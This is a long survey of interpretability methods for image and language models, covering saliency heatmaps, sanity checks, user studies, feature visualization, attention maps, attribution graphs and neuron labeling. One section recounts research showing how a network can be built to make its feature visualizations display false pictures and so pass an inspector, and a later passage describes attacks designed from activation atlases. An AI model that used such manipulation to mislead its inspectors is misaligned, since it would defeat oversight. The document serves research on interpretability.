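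Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to make heatmaps for both models, and the results looked very different. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the watermark. Visualization played an enabling role here, since nobody had used an algorithm to look for watermarks.

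The heatmap gave Lapuschkin and colleagues reason to suspect that the Fisher vector model relied on the watermark, and they checked this in three ways. They found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse images in the data. When they edited the watermark out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. The car test is the most convincing, because it produced the predicted mistake in a picture without a horse. The edits also don't depend on LRP, so the conclusion would stand even if LRP were unreliable.

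The same model recognized boats largely by the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as "aeroplane". In some photographs, the boats lowered the score for "boat" because they covered water. A heatmap that dropped negative values would have left those boats blank.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and failed when it could not see them.

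People can also look at heatmaps and miss a shortcut. The neural network recognized some aeroplanes by the padding, the extra pixels added at the borders to make the photographs square. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only after an algorithm grouped similar heatmaps, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. Both shortcuts were also in a specific part of the image. If a classifier relied on a photograph's overall tint, its heatmap would have no particular spot to highlight.

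### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to saliency heatmaps without using any model. A heatmap that outlines a bird may therefore not be good evidence that the network recognized the bird. They designed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what a network has learned.

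The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares its maps of the same image before and after. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages from the layers nearest the output down to the first layer. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

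For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess about new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed in the first test, even when the network had no learned weights left. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's.

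With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the shape of the bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, and the maps remained similar when Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values. But when they included the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer would probably have missed this change in a map of absolute values, but might have noticed it with a diverging colour scale.

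This is partly because both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through regardless of the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this effect and found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

The network's structure also affects the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 pixels across an image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine responses around the pixel are above zero. In a plain area of sky, the same responses are above zero around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, this pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.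 The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

### What passing or failing means

Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped invent integrated gradients, were the first to reply. They were answering an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had compared only absolute values. They looked at its results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives those pixels a value of exactly zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros will look highly correlated even if their other values are random.

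When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got from multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept all the pixels but restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They cautioned that this did not make the maps trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues responded to the criticism in their main paper by reporting results with and without signs.

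Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network should. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. In their examples, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

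*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem with the test. Pure noise gets an excellent score because the test rewards maps that change, and two sets of random dots have almost nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map might not change much when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't use that patch, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it dark in both cases. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, and randomizing certain layers in one such network left many of the class scores similar.

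They then ranked the methods with a different test, blurring the areas each map marked as important and measuring how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing the order from the randomization test. Several of these researchers had developed LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't weaken their mathematical argument about noise.

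The point about lower layers does not cover the last stage of the original experiment, in which every layer was random and the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same. Yona and Greenfeld's objection does. The safest reading is probably that a failure shows a map to be uninformative about learning on those particular images, while a pass shows very little. A failure can also be easy to turn into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got gradient × input and LRP through the tests by making the classes compete for pixels.

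By 2026, randomization had become a routine check on new methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of faithfulness and describes a newer version that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomized all the weights of a network and reported that the regions highlighted before and after overlapped by only about 4% on average across 100 images.

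Researchers now tend to put less weight on the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between maps produced by one method, SplitLRP, before and after randomizing three layers. A checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes at least one randomization check and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. The paper also warns against using a largely insensitive method alone to support strong claims about a particular model's reasoning.

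*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes extending the idea well beyond heatmaps. The title refers to a demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity. Under the proposal, any finding about a trained network should have to beat the same analysis of a random one, much as a drug has to beat a placebo. The paper calls this a low bar, which fits the test's history fairly well.

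### Can people predict what the model will do?

Tests that randomize weights or blur pixels don't involve the people who read the heatmaps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people how a classifier behaves. The idea was that anyone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new images, including its mistakes.

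The study recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 in each of three scenarios. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with each of these groups assigned one of six heatmap methods. Nobody saw heatmaps while predicting, because a heatmap can give away the answer.

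One comparison group saw no heatmaps. The other, the control group, saw heatmaps computed from the image without the model, to test whether any heatmap would help by making people look more carefully.

The first scenario used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. In the first and third scenarios, half the images were ones the model misclassified, so knowing the animals did not help. The table shows each group's accuracy across the rounds, relative to a value of 1 for the group without heatmaps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

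| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (made without the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps helped a lot with huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. The gains were smaller for leaves, and different methods did best. For foxes, no method significantly improved predictions.

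The control heatmaps did not produce similar gains, so extra attention is unlikely to explain the improvement. There is only weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' further suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Compared with the group without heatmaps, the control group did slightly better on the leaves and only slightly worse in the other two scenarios.

Colin and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the failure with foxes. A standard measure of faithfulness, which tracks the model's score as highlighted pixels are deleted, did not predict which heatmaps helped people. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure either.

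The researchers favor the explanation that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. The snow behind a husky is in a different place from the animal, so a highlighted background reveals the shortcut. With two kinds of fox, the heatmap might highlight the ears of both, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the network was using their shape, their size or something else. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports the explanation, but three scenarios are too few to confirm it.

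In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which retells the study, Fel (2024) concludes that heatmaps are enough to expose biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. The watermark fits this pattern well.

Many evaluations ask people only for their opinion of a heatmap, and opinions would not reveal a failure like the one with the foxes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of a classifier. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the network's feature maps.

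The students rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and one about whether they trusted the classification. The ordinary classifier averaged 2.08 for information and 2.02 for trust. The adversarial version averaged 2.99 and 3.08, and the smoothed version 3.33 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed version's map the easiest to understand.

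None of these questions had a right answer, and the students never had to predict what a classifier would do. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object". But an edge detector's output also matches the object, and a faithful map of the watermark classifier would not match it. The trust ratings did not follow accuracy on unattacked images either. On CIFAR-10, one of the two image sets in the study, the ordinary classifier was right 90.9% of the time and the smoothed one 80.8%. The smoothed classifier resisted attacks far better, but the students did not know which version they were seeing.

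The smoothed maps may still be better explanations. In separate automated tests, Bhusal and colleagues found that the maps were more stable than the adversarial version's and about as faithful. But the ratings don't show that anyone understood the classifiers better. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) relied on ratings in a similar way, asking 21 volunteers to judge the quality and helpfulness of written summaries of heatmaps. Prediction tests also have limits. A doctor or factory inspector who sees a heatmap has to judge the case in front of them, and only trials of real decisions can show whether the heatmap helps.

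### Why this class, or why this class and not another?

A heatmap can be faithful without explaining what the reader wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies a dog as a husky. One person may want to know why it chose "husky", and another why it chose "husky" rather than "Shih Tzu". The texture of the fur might distinguish the two breeds but not a dog from a cat. If a heatmap highlights the fur without specifying the comparison, readers have to guess which one it explains.

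The earlier example with ears and grass shows how much the question can matter. Suppose the main rival to "husky" is "wolf", which has weights of 1 for the ears and −1 for the grass. Subtracting the wolf weights from the husky weights leaves 0 for the ears and 0.5 for the grass, so a Grad-CAM map of the difference between the two scores is dark on the left and has a value of 1 in both cells on the right.

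The ears are no longer highlighted because they support both classes equally. The grass is now highlighted because it counts more heavily against "wolf" than against "husky". The ordinary map highlighted only the top left, so the two maps share no bright cells, even though both are correct and come from the same network. The ordinary map would mislead someone who wanted to know why the animal was not a wolf. Grad-CAM did well in the real husky and wolf experiment, presumably because the background there counted in favour of the predicted class.

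Elisha and colleagues sort saliency maps by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise if the map explains one class by itself, and contrastive if it explains one class relative to another. Granularity is whether the map explains a narrow class, such as "husky", or a broad group, such as "dog". The two can be mixed, for example to explain why a dog is a husky and not some other breed. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients are normally pointwise and explain a single narrow class.

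The usual tests of faithfulness have the same narrow focus, because they delete highlighted pixels and track the score of only one class. A map of the ears would pass such a test for "husky" even though the ears don't help rule out "wolf". Elisha and colleagues propose four new measures and apply them to ten saliency methods and four types of network. The measure for comparing two classes deletes the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracks the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

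All four measures are automatic, so they can show that a map fits a question but not that a reader has understood the answer. For example, participants in the fox study had to work out why the network answered "kit fox" and not "red fox", which is a contrastive question, but they were given pointwise heatmaps. A contrastive map might have directed them to a more useful part of the head, but they would still have had to work out what the network was detecting there. Some designers try to convey this with sketches or interactive heatmaps.

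## Pictures and diagrams of what happens inside a network

A heatmap shows where in an image a network responded, but not what it responded to. To find that out, researchers look at the parts of the network that responded. For image networks, they have mostly synthesized a picture for each part. For language models, they use attention maps, diagrams of connected steps and pages of example text.

### Making an image that activates a unit

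Researchers call the part of a network they are studying a unit, which can be one neuron, a whole feature map or the score for a class. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes how to make an image that activates a unit strongly. The software starts with random noise, runs it through the trained network and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel. A plain saliency map would display this gradient, but the software uses it to change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, leaving the network's weights fixed. It then repeats the process many times.

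This procedure, known as gradient ascent, searches for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty, called a regularizer, is needed because gradient ascent alone mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. An image's score is its activation minus λ times its penalty. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, while an image of smooth curves has an activation of 7 and a penalty of 2. With λ = 0, the noisy image scores higher, 10 to 7. With λ = 1, the curves score higher, 5 to 2. The unit is the same in both cases, so the person who sets λ partly decides what the picture shows.

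The picture also depends on the kind of regularizer. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which the unit may respond to. Another technique shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes build up. The most realistic pictures come from adding a second model, trained on photographs, to restrict the search to images that resemble them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from which model. For example, the second model may have added the nose to a dog's face because dogs in photographs have noses, even if the unit does not respond to noses.

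To make a picture of a class, the software can maximize either the class's score or its probability. Maximizing the probability is riskier, because the easiest way to raise it is often to make the other classes unlikely. A picture of "husky" made this way might mostly avoid wolf features instead of showing husky ones.

### Fur, balls and a neuron for cats and cars

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the method to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Their results for one neuron show that a single picture can easily be misleading. The picture had eyes and downward curves, so the neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesized several images at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur,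 which suggested that the neuron detected fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The extra term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. But it also revealed neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, which responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, became the standard example. The three researchers took this neuron as a sign that single neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

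In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues drew diagrams of groups of connected units, which they called circuits. In one circuit, a car detector combines signals from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer. Windows raise its activation when they appear at the top of the area it responds to, and wheels when they appear at the bottom. In the next layer, the car detector seemed to spread its signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition. They hypothesized that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely appear together. If that is right, a picture of one neuron will often show several things, however well the software draws it.

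### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Photographs that activate a unit strongly are an alternative to synthesized images and are much easier to find. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The main experiment had ten participants. A second experiment, with 23, repeated the comparison and varied how the reference images were presented.

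Synthesized images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. On correct answers, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People who knew the technique or had experience with such networks did no better than laypeople. In this test, hand-picked units were not significantly easier than random ones. This matters because published visualizations often show hand-picked units, which might have made the method look better than it is.

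The task arguably favoured photographs, because someone can match one picture of a car with another without knowing which part of the car matters to the unit. Synthesized images are supposed to be better at separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly. The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five kinds of reference image.

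| Reference images | Which new photograph? | Which covered copy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesized | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks. In the second, people without references reached 60%, perhaps because covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the activation. Synthesized images raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. Photographs no longer had an advantage, but synthesized images did not do significantly better than them. Neither a mixture of the two nor photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch did better than the other references. Two of the researchers took the test and did about as well as the other participants.

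The pictures give people information about units, but none that they could not get from a page of well-chosen photographs. The results cover only one network, one way of making the pictures, and strong activations. A unit that matters at its peak activation may do something else at half that strength.

### Networks built to show false pictures

Someone who controls a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). Synthesized images look little like photographs at any stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The researchers trained a small classifier that told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy, and wired it into InceptionV1 as a switch.

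In an illustration by Geirhos and colleagues, a new unit copies a feather detector when the input is a photograph and a doughnut detector when the input is synthetic. The unit switches between the two by pushing the unwanted signal far below zero, so that ReLU blocks it. It therefore responds to feathers in ordinary use, but feature visualization produces a picture of a doughnut because gradient ascent follows the doughnut detector. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

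Their second method needs no classifier because synthesized images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. An added unit can therefore stay inactive for all photographs and determine the picture only when activation exceeds the level photographs reach. This method made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues later showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) that an attacker can manipulate the pictures without altering the network's architecture.

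A company could in principle use such tricks to get a model past an inspector. Geirhos and colleagues doubt this will happen often and were more interested in ordinary networks. They reasoned that a good synthesized image of a cat should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, but it mostly took a different path through the network. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that nobody can guarantee the pictures are reliable without already knowing a lot about the network.

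Their experiment undermines the argument that a picture must show what a unit detects simply because the unit responds to it strongly. But their conclusion seems too strong as a description of what people can learn. Using only the pictures, Borowski's participants went from near chance to 82% at predicting responses to photographs.

### Attention maps

Gradient ascent suits images because a pixel's brightness can change in small steps. There is no word halfway between "cat" and "car", so researchers working on language models have relied on other displays. Current language models are transformers, a type of network that moves information between words in a step called attention. The oldest display in common use shows this step.

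A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, several components called attention heads give every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The weight that token i gives token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the two tokens. The weights for each token add up to 1. The head multiplies a further list of numbers from each token, its value, by the weight and adds up the results. An attention map draws the weights as a grid of shaded squares or as lines of different thickness between words. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a thick line from "it" to "trophy" looks like an account of how the model understood the pronoun.

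Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this kind of reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained text classifiers with attention on tasks such as judging film reviews. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed it. For many texts, they could substitute very different weights and get nearly the same output. They argued that if a map highlighting "dreadful" and a map highlighting "the" can both accompany the same verdict, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

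Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so replacing the weights by hand, one text at a time, does not create a model that would produce the new weights itself. They trained complete models to give similar outputs with different attention. When they transferred the weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately, the original model's weights helped more than the contrived ones, so they had captured something about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. On some of the datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well, so there was little for attention to explain.

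Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an "explanation". An applicant contesting a refusal needs to know what the refusal depended on, and for that purpose Jain and Wallace's objection is hard to answer. A researcher who wants to know where a head took its information from can read it off the map. Even then, the map shows only the weights, and a word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. If "trophy" has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, and "suitcase" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, their contributions are 0.07 and 0.6, so "suitcase" contributes over eight times as much despite having the thinner line.

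Both studies used small classifiers, and the maps are harder to interpret in large language models. After a few layers, the numbers at the position of "trophy" also contain information from the surrounding words, so a line to that position does not necessarily show attention to the word itself. There are also too many maps to look at. In June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce HeadVis, a browser that covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. A browser like this can help someone choose a head to examine, but they still have to switch the head off and see what the model does to learn whether it matters.

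### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and the next word. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer language model. They assumed that single neurons respond to too many unrelated concepts to serve as its boxes, so they first replaced the neurons.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called an MLP. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs. Its units are called features, and training penalizes their activity, so only a few are active for any token. A feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model.

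The replacement model makes mistakes, so the software corrects it for the particular prompt. It fixes the attention weights at their values in the original model and, wherever the transcoder's output was wrong, adds an error node containing whatever was missing. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

An edge represents the direct effect of one node on another. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature is its activation multiplied by a constant weight. If a feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a second feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. The software calculates an edge from every active feature, error node and input token to every later feature and to the candidate next words. The resulting graph is far too big to draw, so a pruning algorithm removes nodes and edges with little influence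 on the output. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounted for.

Hundreds of features can remain, and many seem to mean almost the same thing. A researcher reads examples of text that activate each one, labels it, and groups similar features.

Anthropic's researchers published a short example from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to a group of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" lead to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups make the output "Austin" more likely, partly through features that promote that particular word. The model therefore seems to identify the state first, although the state is not named in the prompt. The graph also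 has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then tested the diagram on the original model. They suppressed the Texas group and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model produced "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas group does what its label implies, because if the label were wrong, there would be no reason to expect that particular city.

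The graph leaves out a lot, though. Without the error nodes, the best replacement model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version, says that graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps.

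That public version, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs for open models, displays them in the same interactive viewer as the original work, and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced a form of circuit tracing that includes attention.

### How a feature gets its label

A box marked "Texas" is useful only if the label is accurate, and most readers never see where the label came from. Feature browsers let them check the evidence behind it. The best-known browser is Neuronpedia, which by November 2026 offered pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. A typical page shows a short label for the unit, passages of text with the words that activate it shaded, and the words it makes more likely.

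To label a unit, software runs the model over a large body of text and saves the passages where the unit is most active. A language model then describes what these passages have in common. Another language model uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in new text, and the software scores the description by comparing these predictions with the real activations.

Describing a neuron by the passages that activate it most can mislead. Different collections of text give the same neuron different descriptions. The top passages also leave out weak activations, which may have little in common with strong ones. And a description of what activates a unit may miss what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the model Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the output, both for a prompt about the password-cracking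 program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description does not mention John. From the shaded passages alone, the neuron would seem to mix computer security with the Bible, but the words it promotes make the link obvious.

A feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model learned. When researchers trained the same kinds of features on networks with random weights, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish learned computation from artifacts. Some saliency maps also look similar for random and trained networks.

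### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped write the work on circuits that made superposition famous, and he now works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of models. He went back to the grid of images for neuron 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds wondering what single thing it could show. He decided it was a V shape, common to cats' faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

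Cammarata also withdrew the car circuit as evidence for superposition. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog units, some later unit should have recovered it, but he says none does. He attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

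In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, calling each side a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models, tools and units. A fairer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, where Cammarata says about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model that gave 1.7%, have one main meaning. That is still an enormous change, though part of it may come from a broader definition of one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind,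 thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata himself says the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what an observer counts as one thing.

Other studies depend less on that judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, a widely used relative of the transcoder. They also developed a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled,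 a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. A neuron may therefore respond to many things across a body of text but still do one understandable thing on any given occasion.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and described them in ordinary language. A second model, given only the description, judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model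 could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is feature visualization in words, and the warning about extreme inputs probably applies to it too.

Neurons have an advantage over transcoder features in diagrams because they are parts of the model itself. There is no replacement to train, and the diagram needs no error nodes for what a replacement gets wrong. The diagram can also leave out most of the weakest activations. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% on every pass, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's positive and negative sides should probably have separate boxes, each showing both what activates the neuron and what it adds to the output. Showing only one of these can make a neuron unreadable, as it does for the John neuron.

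Diagrams will still need to show neurons in groups. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A diagram of how a model recalls a capital city would therefore have many sensibly labeled boxes to arrange.

### Confirming what someone saw

Some uses of these displays are clearly facilitating. For example, the edges of an attribution graph are numbers computed by software, and they could be listed in a sorted table instead. Visualization played an enabling role when a researcher followed the edges from Dallas and noticed that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, because no algorithm had been programmed to look for a state the model had not named.

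OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019) describes activation atlases, which arrange synthesized pictures of many combinations of neurons on a plane. An atlas of how one network distinguished woks from frying pans showed the expected differences in shape, but also showed that noodles counted towards "wok". Adding noodles to the corner of photographs fooled the network 45% of the time, and other attacks that people designed from the atlases succeeded up to 93% of the time. These success rates do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture, though testing other foods in the same corner would help show whether noodles in particular were responsible.

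OpenAI found something similar in CLIP, a network trained on images together with text. Its neurons responded to high-level concepts such as famous people and regions of the world. Some responded to written words as well as to pictures, which suggested that text in an image could mislead the network. Researchers confirmed this by sticking written labels on objects, which CLIP then often classified as whatever the labels named.

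Neuron 4e:55 shows why this kind of test is necessary. Experts looked at the same grid of images for years and saw an arbitrary mixture, until one of them saw a V shape in a few seconds. Both readings fit the pictures that suggested them. The V shape gains support from inputs that would not be expected if the neuron simply responded to cats and cars, such as the corner of a pool table. It would be better still to write the prediction down first, choose new images to match it, and include some pointed objects that should fail to activate the neuron if the reading is wrong.

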